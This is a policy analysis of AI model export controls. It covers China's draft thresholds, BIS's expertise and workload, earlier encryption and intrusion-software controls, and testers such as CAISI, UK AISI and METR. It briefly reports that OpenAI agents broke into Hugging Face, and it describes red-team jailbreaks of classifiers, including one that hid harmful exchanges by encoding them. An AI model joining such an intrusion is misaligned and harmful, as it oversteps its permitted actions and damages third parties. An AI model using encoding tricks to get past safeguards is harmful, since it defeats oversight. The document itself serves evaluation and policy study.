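ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached the draft's limit of 10^26 training operations by October 20, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four Chinese models had passed the alternative limit of 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8.

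The gap between the two results comes largely from a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on any one token. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active at a time, on 30 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters count toward compute, so the total is 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^25 operations. If all 2 trillion parameters worked on every token, the total would be 3.6 × 10^26. A compute threshold alone would cover only the second version. The parameter test covers both, though a developer can avoid it by building a model slightly under the limit.

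The draft's third test is whether a model ranks in the global top ten, and that ranking can also be based on worldwide usage or training efficiency. ChinaTalk points out that a weaker model could therefore qualify simply because many people use it. MOFCOM can use the rankings instead of testing models itself, but it may have no control over them.

Some other entries in the draft depend on what an AI system does, whatever its size. China would ban the export of technology for AI that autonomously generates and alters malicious code, and would require a licence for certain AI-assisted tools that search for software flaws. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies to classify their technology by its performance, actual function and intended purpose rather than by product name. It also describes a licence requirement for models whose training used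 "important data", a legal category of sensitive information. A model can be exempt if such data made up no more than 0.1% of the total, which can be checked by counting, but its developer must also meet other conditions. One is that the model's answers do not reproduce the data, and checking this requires a test.

MOFCOM gave further details in a Q&A, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The controls would exempt lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device, as well as online use. Companies that put a restricted model on their own cloud servers abroad or publish AI technology as open source could get an automatic licence. Technology that is already public would not need a licence.

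These arrangements fit poorly with the safety reasons that MOFCOM gives. A developer would face the fullest review when it delivers weights to one foreign customer, and almost none when it publishes them for anyone to download. Yet a developer can't recall published weights, and people who download them can remove the safeguards. MOFCOM says the easier treatment is meant to encourage open-source development.

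The licensing part was still a draft when comments closed on November 15, the deadline given in National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described it as a draft two days later, but the firm's analysis used documents from October 17 or earlier. Registration has been required since October 16. Companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user, or let a foreign owner take control of it, including in deals already under way. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk reports that companies must give details on the form such as the recipient, the user, the end use and the level of secrecy. Most of this resembles an ordinary export application, and MOFCOM learns little from it about how a model behaves.

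The science ministry also takes part in licensing. Under rules the two ministries issued in 2009, an exporter of restricted technology applies to its provincial commerce department. That department reviews the trade side, and the provincial science department reviews the technology. MOFCOM did not say in its questions and answers whether provincial offices would also judge frontier models.

### A small hacking model and a large weather model

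The table below compares two invented models. The first, trained mainly on computer code and a stronger model's answers, is very good at finding software flaws. The second can only forecast the weather. For simplicity, both models use all their parameters on every piece of data.

| | Small hacking model | Large weather model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Pieces of training data | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
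| Training operations | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Result under a 10^26-operation threshold | No license | License |
| Result under a 2-trillion-parameter threshold | No license | License |
| Capability evaluation with 50 flawed programs | Finds 40 of the flaws | Finds none |

If the aim is to control hacking, both thresholds misclassify both models. The capability evaluation classifies them correctly, but somebody has to choose the programs, run the tests and decide how many flaws are too many. MOFCOM's draft might still cover the small model through its entry on tools that search for flaws, or through the top-ten test if a recognized organization ranked the model's hacking ability. In either case, someone would have to examine what the model can do.

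The thresholds do have advantages. A developer can work out the result before it spends money on training, and two officials who look at the same records should reach the same answer without needing to know how to attack a computer. MOFCOM says it consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies before it published the draft. A threshold lets an agency use that kind of expertise once, when it writes the rule, instead of for every export.

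A fixed limit on training operations also goes out of date. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, they can get the same ability from fewer operations, so the limit misses a growing number of capable models. MOFCOM promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, but removing entries does not bring in small models that become dangerous. An agency could instead use a threshold to decide which models to test, and restrict only those that do badly. The weather model would then get its approval after a short delay, but the small hacking model would still fall below the threshold and go untested.

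A compute threshold would not have helped with the problem in June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different safeguards but share one underlying model, so their training compute is the same. That figure also stayed the same when Anthropic added the new classifier, so a threshold could not have distinguished the version of Fable 5 that Lutnick stopped from the one he allowed.

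## The expertise export-control agencies have and how they have borrowed more

BIS employs engineers, chemists, biologists, trade analysts and criminal investigators. No public count exists of how many could test an AI model. Kessler pointed Congress to CAISI for such assessments. BIS has often had to make decisions about technology its own staff could not fully judge, and it has borrowed expertise in several ways, with mixed results.

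### Staff and workload

Export Administration, the division of the Bureau of Industry and Security that reviews license applications and writes the rules, has hardly grown since 2013. Most of the bureau's new positions went to an office that tries to keep foreign adversaries out of American communications and data systems, and most of the rest went to Export Enforcement, which investigates violations. The table combines counts from GAO with 2025 figures from the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*.

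| | 2013 | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Funded positions, all of BIS | 403 | 585 (2024) |
| Funded positions, Export Administration | 217 | 218 (2024) |
| Funded positions, Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 (2024) |
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 (2023), about 30,500 (2025) |
| Checks on foreign buyers | 1,033 | 1,509 (2023), 1,840 (2025) |

BIS processed about 114 applications per position in Export Administration in 2013 and about 174 in 2023. These ratios are only a rough guide, because many people in the division do other work, such as investigating whether imports threaten national security. About 9% of the bureau's positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024.

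GAO found that BIS had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016. BIS told the auditors that it had used a staffing model in 2024 to work out how many enforcement and technical experts it needed, but it did not give them the model. This makes it hard to say how many specialists the agency lacks, in AI or any other field.

Applications now take longer. According to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, BIS reported an average of 38 days in fiscal 2023. BIS reports that the average reached 60 days in 2024, under President Biden, and by 2025 it was 62 days. Most of the slowdown therefore came before Lutnick and Kessler took office. In a July 2026 letter to them, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the 2023 and 2025 figures and wrote that the agency's work appeared to have "ground to a halt" under the two men.

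The average may also leave out the longest delays, since it covers only applications that BIS has finished. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), some companies reported applications pending for one to two years. Only 30% of respondents believed that BIS follows its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47% for other export-control agencies. These companies want their licenses approved, so they are not neutral. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites industry data showing an average of 76 days for chip exports to allies in the first half of 2025.

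BIS processed about a fifth fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023, so workload alone can't explain the delays. The agency says it has stopped "rubber-stamping" applications, and a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews at the end of the year. Staff losses probably contributed. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* describes significant turnover, and Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing* reports a loss of nearly 20% of licensing staff. The 20% is a press figure, and BIS's annual report doesn't give the number of departures or licensing officers. The similar figure in Warren's letter is for the whole Commerce Department, and she asked BIS how many of its own people had left.

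Funding is less of a problem than it was. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that Congress gave BIS $191 million in fiscal 2024 and $235 million in fiscal 2026. The agency has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, mainly to catch more smugglers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

### What the staff know

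The technical staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) know a lot about physical goods. In its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), BIS counted 33 technical employees who determine, for about 150 criminal investigators, whether an item needed a license. If an investigator finds servers on their way to a front company in Malaysia, for example, an engineer works out whether the chips inside exceed the limits on the control list, and may later explain this to a jury. BIS asked for 19 more of these employees, whom it described as "engineers, chemists, biologists". Some of the engineers may well know machine learning, but the request does not mention it.

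BIS also has considerable experience checking buyers. In fiscal 2025 it carried out 1,840 checks in 73 countries, mostly through its own officers at embassies and consulates. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. An officer can visit a warehouse and see whether a machine is where the buyer said it would be. Such visits would help with a stolen copy of a model's weights installed on a known server, but they are of little use against a customer who uses a model online under a false name.

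BIS's office for communications technology comes closest to testing software. BIS writes that the office's staff analyze hardware and software and use intelligence about cyber threats. They wrote the rule that bans certain Chinese and Russian software from new cars. Their main concern is whether a hostile government could use a supplier to spy or cause damage, so some of them may know how to reverse-engineer a program. Red-teaming a model's safeguards requires different skills, such as finding a series of innocent-looking requests that together produce an attack.

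Knowledge of chips does help with compute thresholds. If a developer used 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total would be about 6 × 10^25 operations. An engineer at BIS could check that total from purchase records and electricity bills and tell that the model was below a limit of 10^26 operations, but she would learn nothing about the model's safeguards.

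The Fable order doesn't appear to have changed the agency's hiring plans, although the 2027 budget request predates the order. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, two weeks after Lutnick lifted the order, for 370 more enforcement positions and 38 for engineers and other technical experts, who would support enforcement through technical assessments and licensing determinations. His prepared testimony does not mention testing AI models, even though the hearing's title included "the AI Arms Race."

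### Earlier attempts to build AI skill

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to acquire some AI expertise in 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful models and owners of large computing clusters. In its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), BIS asked for about $8.9 million and ten positions to carry out the order.

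Three of those positions were in Export Administration, for one senior trade and industry analyst and two less senior ones. This part of the request was for $5.6 million, including about $4.8 million for services from outside the federal government. The analysts' first-year salaries came to less than $300,000. The other seven positions, in the communications-technology office, were for a policy writer, four compliance investigators and two intelligence researchers. These seven staff would have worked on rules requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who might train dangerous models.

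None of the ten job titles appears to be for someone who would test a model. BIS planned to run a survey, hire contractors and analyze the answers, which is close to its existing work on the defense industry. It also asked for $4 million to buy data and analysis from the private sector, whose expertise it said "exceeds BIS's current capabilities". Congress never passed that budget, and a stopgap law kept BIS at $191 million for 2025.

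Through the survey, BIS would have collected test results from developers. On September 11, 2024, the agency proposed a rule under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. A developer would have reported to BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent the developer questions about the security of the model's weights, the results of red-team tests, and what it had done about any dangers it found. The developer would have had 30 days to answer.

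Under the proposal, BIS would have learned what developers already knew, which is quite a lot. But the proposal did not require independent tests or give BIS a way to compare results from companies that had tested their models differently. A developer that tested thoroughly might have reported more failures than one that did little testing. The proposal also gave BIS no power to stop a release.

BIS asked for comments on how often companies should report, how it should store the information and whether the thresholds were right. Republican critics of Biden's order objected that the Defense Production Act was not meant for regulating AI. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, so the agency never had to answer the comments and no longer needed the ten positions.

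In *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* (2026), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends that BIS start much smaller, by trying out language models for commodity classification, the job of matching an item to a code on the control list. This would free up staff and give the agency experience running AI tools.

IAPS gave a few sample items to Claude Opus 4.8, which could look up the regulations. The model recognized an Nvidia circuit board from a photograph and correctly combined rules from different parts of the regulations. But it sometimes relied on hints in the question, such as numbers that happened to match a limit on the list. IAPS calls the results preliminary and wants tests with real data sheets, which are full of irrelevant detail. It adds that checking a classification takes as much work as making one, so the tool saves no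 labor unless it is at least as reliable as a licensing officer.

The plan is sensible, but BIS would learn only part of what it needs from it. To run the pilot properly, officials would have to learn that a model can score well on a badly designed test. They would learn this using questions that mostly have a correct answer, in a field where they have more expertise than the model. A safeguard test has no such set of correct answers, and the tester has to think like an attacker. IAPS itself suggests that BIS ask CAISI for advice on using AI securely.

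### Interagency review

The oldest way for BIS to borrow judgment is to ask other departments about a license application. The Defense Department contributes knowledge of weapons and military uses, the Energy Department of nuclear technology, and the State Department of foreign governments and treaties. If their recommendations still conflict after the usual 30 days, the case goes through these steps, which President Clinton set out in Executive Order 12981 in 1995:

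1. The Operating Committee, which has members from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, takes up the case. The chair, a Commerce official, hears the arguments and decides alone.
2. A department that disagrees has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials at the level of assistant secretary decide by majority vote.
3. The next appeal, also within five days, goes to a board of cabinet members chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, who again vote.
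4. A department that loses there can appeal to the President.

CSIS writes that the 90-day clock can stop only in a few circumstances, such as while BIS waits for an applicant to answer a question.

This arrangement gives technical experts influence. An engineer at the Defense Department who thinks a sensor would improve a Chinese missile can persuade her department to raise an objection that BIS can't simply ignore. These experts also don't depend on the exporter for their information.

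The departments don't always see the evidence. BIS writes reports on how trustworthy foreign buyers are, but keeps them on a classified website that few people in the other departments can use. Energy officials told GAO that they sometimes don't know such a report exists. Some reviewers have recommended denial just to force a dispute, because BIS shares more information at that stage.

BIS has also changed the outcome of reviews afterwards. Defense officials said that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS admitted this for five and said that the conditions were redundant or did not apply. It may have been right about some, but it had not asked the people who wrote them. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult before removing conditions. In her letter of July 2026, Warren asked whether the two committees were still meeting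 regularly.

The same could easily happen with a model. Suppose CAISI found that a model's safeguards failed against patient attackers, and advised that the developer give access only to users whose identity the developer had checked. An official who had not read the test results might drop that condition because it seemed to duplicate a general promise in the application. The June order had no such condition to drop, because Commerce did not use interagency review.

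In November 2026 other parts of the government went further and wrote a rule for BIS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the rule on access to chips in foreign data centers, describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's foreign-policy and security staff. BIS does not explain why, but the White House and Treasury may have wanted control over the policy. A shortage of expertise seems an unlikely reason, because chips and computing capacity are what BIS's engineers know best. Companies with technical questions about the rule have to ask BIS, even though it did not write the rule.

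### Technical advisory committees

BIS also gets advice from technical advisory committees, whose members come from companies, universities and government. The committees cover fields such as information systems, sensors, materials and emerging technology, and can meet in private to discuss classified or commercially sensitive matters. BIS told GAO that it uses the committees to identify emerging technologies that may need controls.

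The committees are most useful for setting limits. If BIS wants to restrict a type of laser, someone who makes lasers can tell it which power level separates ordinary factory models from military ones, and whether a German company already sells lasers above that level. The adviser may have a commercial reason to prefer a high limit, but members from other companies can contradict her, and BIS can look up the German product.

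These committees are much less useful for an urgent decision about one model. Their members have other jobs and meet only occasionally. The people who know most about frontier models work for a handful of companies, so a committee judging a report about Anthropic's safeguards might have to rely on experts from OpenAI or Google. *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (Office of Michael McCaul, 2026) describes a bill before Congress that would change the committees, though it presents the bill mainly as a way to keep critical technology from adversaries.

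### Encryption and the National Security Agency

Encryption is the best example of how borrowing technical expertise became routine. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it understands encryption far better than BIS does. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department in 1996, the NSA continued to take part in the reviews.

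A company that wants to sell one of the more sensitive encryption products abroad answers a technical questionnaire about the product's algorithms, the length of its keys, how it creates and stores them, and which communication protocols it uses. Both BIS and the NSA receive the answers. If neither raises a problem within 30 days, not counting time the company spends answering further questions, the company can sell to most customers without an individual license. Some sales to foreign governments still need one.

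The reviewers can do this mostly from documents because encryption has exact, measurable properties. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, and someone who tries them one by one has to test half of them on average. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key, the length above which many products come under the control, has 65,536 times as many. The calculation ignores software mistakes and cleverer attacks, but cryptographers have studied the common algorithms for decades and know fairly well which ones are sound.

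The NSA advised on encryption exports with excellent technical knowledge, but it also had its own interest in the outcome, because strong encryption abroad made it harder for the agency to read foreign messages. In the 1990s the government generally let companies export only weak encryption, often with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke such a key in about eight days using spare time on some 120 computers. The export versions of American web browsers gave their users that level of protection. The government relaxed most of these limits in 2000.

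BIS still borrows from the NSA in other ways. In its 2025 budget request, BIS asked for money to continue a project with the NSA and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. The project is meant to automatically screen the foreign parties in all license applications against intelligence, which helps BIS find suspicious buyers.

### The intrusion-software control

The attempt to control hacking tools went much worse at first, and it took almost eight years to fix. In the early 2010s, reporters and activists found that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The Wassenaar Arrangement added controls in response in December 2013. The Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and then write the lists into their own laws.

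The text defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protective measures. The software also had to either extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. The diplomats knew that controlling all such software would affect a huge number of people, so they left the software itself uncontrolled. They instead controlled the systems and programs for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with it, and the technology for developing it.

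BIS proposed its version on May 20, 2015. It would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada. The agency also planned to refuse most applications for products that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

Security researchers objected because they develop the same things as attackers. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a Finnish company's router. To prove that the flaw is serious, she writes a short program that exploits it and sends it to the company with an explanation of how it works. Export rules might not control the program itself, but they might control her explanation as technology for developing intrusion software. In that case, she would need a license before warning the company, and the router would stay open to attack while she waited. If she published everything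 on her website, she would need no license, because the rules don't cover published information.

Large companies had the same problem with their own staff. An American engineer who discussed an exploit with an Indian colleague in the next office could be making a deemed export. Google wrote in July 2015 that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. Others pointed out that companies use penetration-testing tools, which attack a network with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do.

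BIS later wrote that it had received almost 300 comments, which raised substantial concerns about the proposed rule's effect on legitimate security research. It did not issue the rule. In early 2016 the Commerce Department agreed to seek changes to the international text, and the US delegation took security experts to the negotiations, including Katie Moussouris, who ten years later criticized the government's response to Amazon's report on Fable 5.

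The Wassenaar countries agreed to the main changes in December 2017. They exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They changed the vague phrase about operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which better describes what spyware customers do. They also excluded programs limited to installing updates with the owner's permission.

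BIS published a new rule in October 2021, asked for comments again, and brought it into force in March 2022. The rule created a license exception for authorized cybersecurity exports, which lets companies send these tools to most countries without a license. The exception is much narrower for governments and some private customers in countries such as China and Russia. The exception also doesn't apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the system owner's authorization.

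The final rule thus depends largely on who the customer is and what the exporter knows, which BIS is good at judging. Two weeks after publishing it, BIS put the Israeli spyware company NSO Group on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations. BIS based the decision on evidence that NSO had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against journalists and activists, so officials did not have to decide which code counted as intrusion software.

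The 2013 control partly worked in Europe. Countries there applied it years before the United States did, and in 2016 Italy withdrew the general export license of the spyware maker Hacking Team. The original definition covered the right companies, but it would also have covered the people working against them.

### Why borrowing is harder for AI models

Frontier models raise the same difficulty as intrusion software, because both attackers and defenders use tools that find flaws. The existing control on hacking tools probably doesn't cover a model such as Mythos. It applies to products specially designed to generate or control intrusion software, and Anthropic built a general-purpose model that turned out to be good at writing attacks. A government that rewrote the control to include such models would face the researchers' old objection again, and the objection would now extend to every programmer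 who asks a model to check code.

In 2015 BIS could learn from the objections because it had only proposed the rule. Practitioners used examples to show it where the definition was wrong. An is-informed letter takes effect without a public proposal. In June 2026 the objections came after Anthropic had cut off its customers, and most of the experts who signed the open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross would not have seen the evidence behind Lutnick's order.

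The encryption reviews avoid that problem by consulting experts before the decision, but they depend on the product staying the same. A company can use the same algorithm for ten years, and the NSA's opinion of it will usually remain valid. Anthropic trained and deployed a new classifier for Fable 5 during the eighteen days the order lasted. A 30-day review that began on June 12 would have ended after Fable 5 was back online, and its report would have covered safeguards that Anthropic had already changed.

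Reviewers of encryption also agree on what to ask. They may disagree about whether a foreign bank should have a strong product, but not about whether the product's key has 56 bits or 128. AI safeguards have no equivalent number. One team might fail to find a jailbreak in 100 hours, while another finds one in an afternoon because it knows a trick the first team had never seen. Both reports would be accurate, and the control list would not help a BIS official resolve the difference. The official would need to know how good each team was.

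## The bodies that can test a model for the agency

BIS can ask several bodies to test a model, but none of them can force a developer to provide access to it. Developers grant access because they want the findings or because refusing might annoy the government. What BIS can learn about a model's safeguards therefore depends on how much access the tester can negotiate and on the tester's skill.

### CAISI

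CAISI is the obvious first choice because it is in the same department as BIS. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and voluntary standards but does not regulate. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, though FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main role largely unchanged. By October 2026 it had a third name, which includes "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

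According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. These jobs can conflict, because a finding that an American model had weak safeguards would interest both BIS and a European regulator considering restricting the model.

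OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with CAISI since the Biden years. In 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering tests before and after release, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. White House officials then told CAISI to take down the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story that appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The story does not report that the agreements ended.

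CAISI has a small budget. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* gives its allocation as $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years. Even the larger figure is about 6% of what Congress gave BIS for fiscal 2026. Transformer nevertheless writes that many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend.

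Most of the tests CAISI has published since 2025 are of Chinese models. CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, though behind the leading American ones. It also tested DeepSeek models in 2025 and 2026.

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives an idea of what CAISI can do in about three weeks. Z.ai released the model on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished its 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on July 8. CAISI found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese models with published weights.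 CAISI added that people who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards anyway.

The report combines a capability evaluation with a safeguard test, which is roughly what BIS needed for Fable 5 in June. But anyone can download GLM-5.2, and BIS can't stop Z.ai from publishing its own model. BIS did have power over Fable 5, but CAISI needed Anthropic's cooperation to test it. The public has only Anthropic's summary of what CAISI found.

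CAISI also seems to have had little influence on the June decision. Transformer reports that CAISI had apparently tested the model days before the shutdown, and that its director at the time, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. Neither the government nor the companies had to act on CAISI's findings.

### CAISI's leadership and its independence

CAISI had three leaders between April and July 2026. The first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, left after four days when the White House asked him to resign. The Journal reported that some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, and AP reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent leader.

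A former Anthropic employee who oversees tests of Anthropic's models has a conflict of interest, but CAISI could have kept Burns out of those tests. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them, as Burns and Christiano did. If the government refused to hire people from those companies, it would have few good candidates left.

In early June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the new executive order. CAISI continued to test models internally and still published some work. It released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17, a joint test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, later that month, and security guidance with two other agencies in October. AP's November report that the center "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore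 too broad. However, CAISI doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of an American frontier model since it was told to stop.

Members of both parties objected. On June 26 the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. On August 13 Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick. He complained mainly that CAISI had reportedly left propaganda and censorship out of its latest reports on Chinese models, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had told CAISI to study both. He also asked why officials had blocked CAISI's assessments and removed the notice of its new agreements, and he wanted answers by September 1.

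CAISI can still send results to BIS privately, so the halt mainly keeps them from everyone else. If CAISI publishes a report, a university researcher can find a mistake in the method before BIS relies on it.

More seriously, two former government officials told AP that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP names neither the former officials nor the office. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the center, but sent a general statement that mentioned President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

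Critics told AP that the arrangement might lead the center to change or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring more attention and perhaps more money. AP gives no example of a changed finding, and two anonymous sources are thin evidence for how the arrangement works. A White House angry with a developer might also push for an unfavorable finding, and BIS would have trouble noticing that the finding had been distorted.

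### American security agencies

The executive order of June 2 gave an important part of testing to other agencies. As Budd describes it, the order directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified method for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The agencies also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

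Some officials complained to the Journal that CAISI was already doing this work. But the NSA can probably judge some things better than CAISI. It knows from intelligence which hacking tools foreign governments already have, so it can estimate how much a model would help them. It also knows the weaknesses of the government's own networks, which one official gave as a reason for keeping Mythos locked down in June. The NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which helped write the October guidance.

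Outsiders know very little about the tests. The agencies have not published any results, and the number of people who do the testing is not public. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office declined to give key documents about the voluntary testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for information and reached an agreement with the office in September.

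Some of this secrecy is justified, since a list of successful attacks would help attackers. But secret tests can contain mistakes. Suppose an NSA team tests Fable 5 with an outdated version of the model's classifier and reports that the safeguards fail half the time. If Anthropic saw the report, an engineer could spot the error in minutes. If only officials with clearances see it, they may restrict the model because of a flaw that Anthropic has already fixed.

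The NSA may also favor a particular outcome, since it reportedly pushed for export controls before Fable 5 came out. It uses software flaws for its own spying, so a model that finds them could be both an asset and a danger to it. BIS has relied on the NSA's encryption advice for decades despite similar conflicts of interest, but with encryption, companies know what the NSA is looking at because they answer the technical questions themselves.

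### UK AISI

UK AISI has much more money than CAISI and more than three times as many staff. AP puts CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of the UK budget, and Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, counting the loan. Both comparisons put UK AISI's budget between $80 million and $90 million a year.

Like CAISI, UK AISI can't force a developer to cooperate, but it has a better public record of finding problems. When developers release a new model, they publish a system card, which describes the model and how it was tested. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because developers decide what goes into a system card and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

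UK AISI's work on Anthropic's classifiers illustrates how much access matters. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had let testers from UK AISI and CAISI attack early versions of the classifiers. It gave them models with and without safeguards, internal documents, and the classifiers' scores for each exchange. The testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges by encoding them, and Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards in response. An outsider with an ordinary account would probably have needed much longer to find it, since she would have seen only that the model had refused.

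The two institutes also work together under a memorandum of understanding. In July 2026, before Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, they tested the model for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one part of the test, the leading American models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 produced none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes also used simulated company networks, which UK AISI calls cyber ranges, to see whether a model can carry out a long attack from start to finish. Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

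Relying on UK AISI would carry some risks for BIS. The institute answers to British ministers, who can change its priorities without asking Washington. The June order also cut off British users, which might bias the institute toward restoring access. But UK AISI has less reason than CAISI to defend a decision that Lutnick has already made.

Read literally, the June letter's license requirement covered the British staff of UK AISI, so Anthropic would have needed BIS's permission to let them test the repaired Fable 5. BIS could solve this by adding one sentence that exempts allied testers.

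### Private evaluators

METR is a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems carry out long tasks. Irregular is a security company that has run hacking tests for OpenAI and Anthropic. Such groups can often hire faster than a government can, and they may have seen models from several developers, which helps them compare one model with another.

The main weakness of independent evaluators is that they need the developer's permission. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both promoted independent evaluators, but AP points out that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. If a small firm earned half its income from one developer and found a serious jailbreak a week before a release, it might report the jailbreak honestly but describe it more mildly than it would a rival's. METR faces less of this financial pressure because it says it takes no payment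 from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still can't study an unreleased model without the company's permission.

METR's best-known work of 2026 was an investigation rather than a test before release. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The outside account was useful, but METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to study the agents' reasoning and messages.

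An export-control agency could pay an evaluator itself, which would remove the financial conflict, but the evaluator would still need access. A draft bill in Congress would license independent auditors for models and require frontier developers to have one.

### Amazon and other companies

Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models, but also competes with it by building its own models. Amazon's motive for reporting the jailbreak in June is therefore hard to infer from its business interests. It lost money as an investor and seller when Fable 5 went offline, but it might have gained customers as a competitor. It also had an ordinary reason to report the problem, since hackers with a powerful model could attack its cloud.

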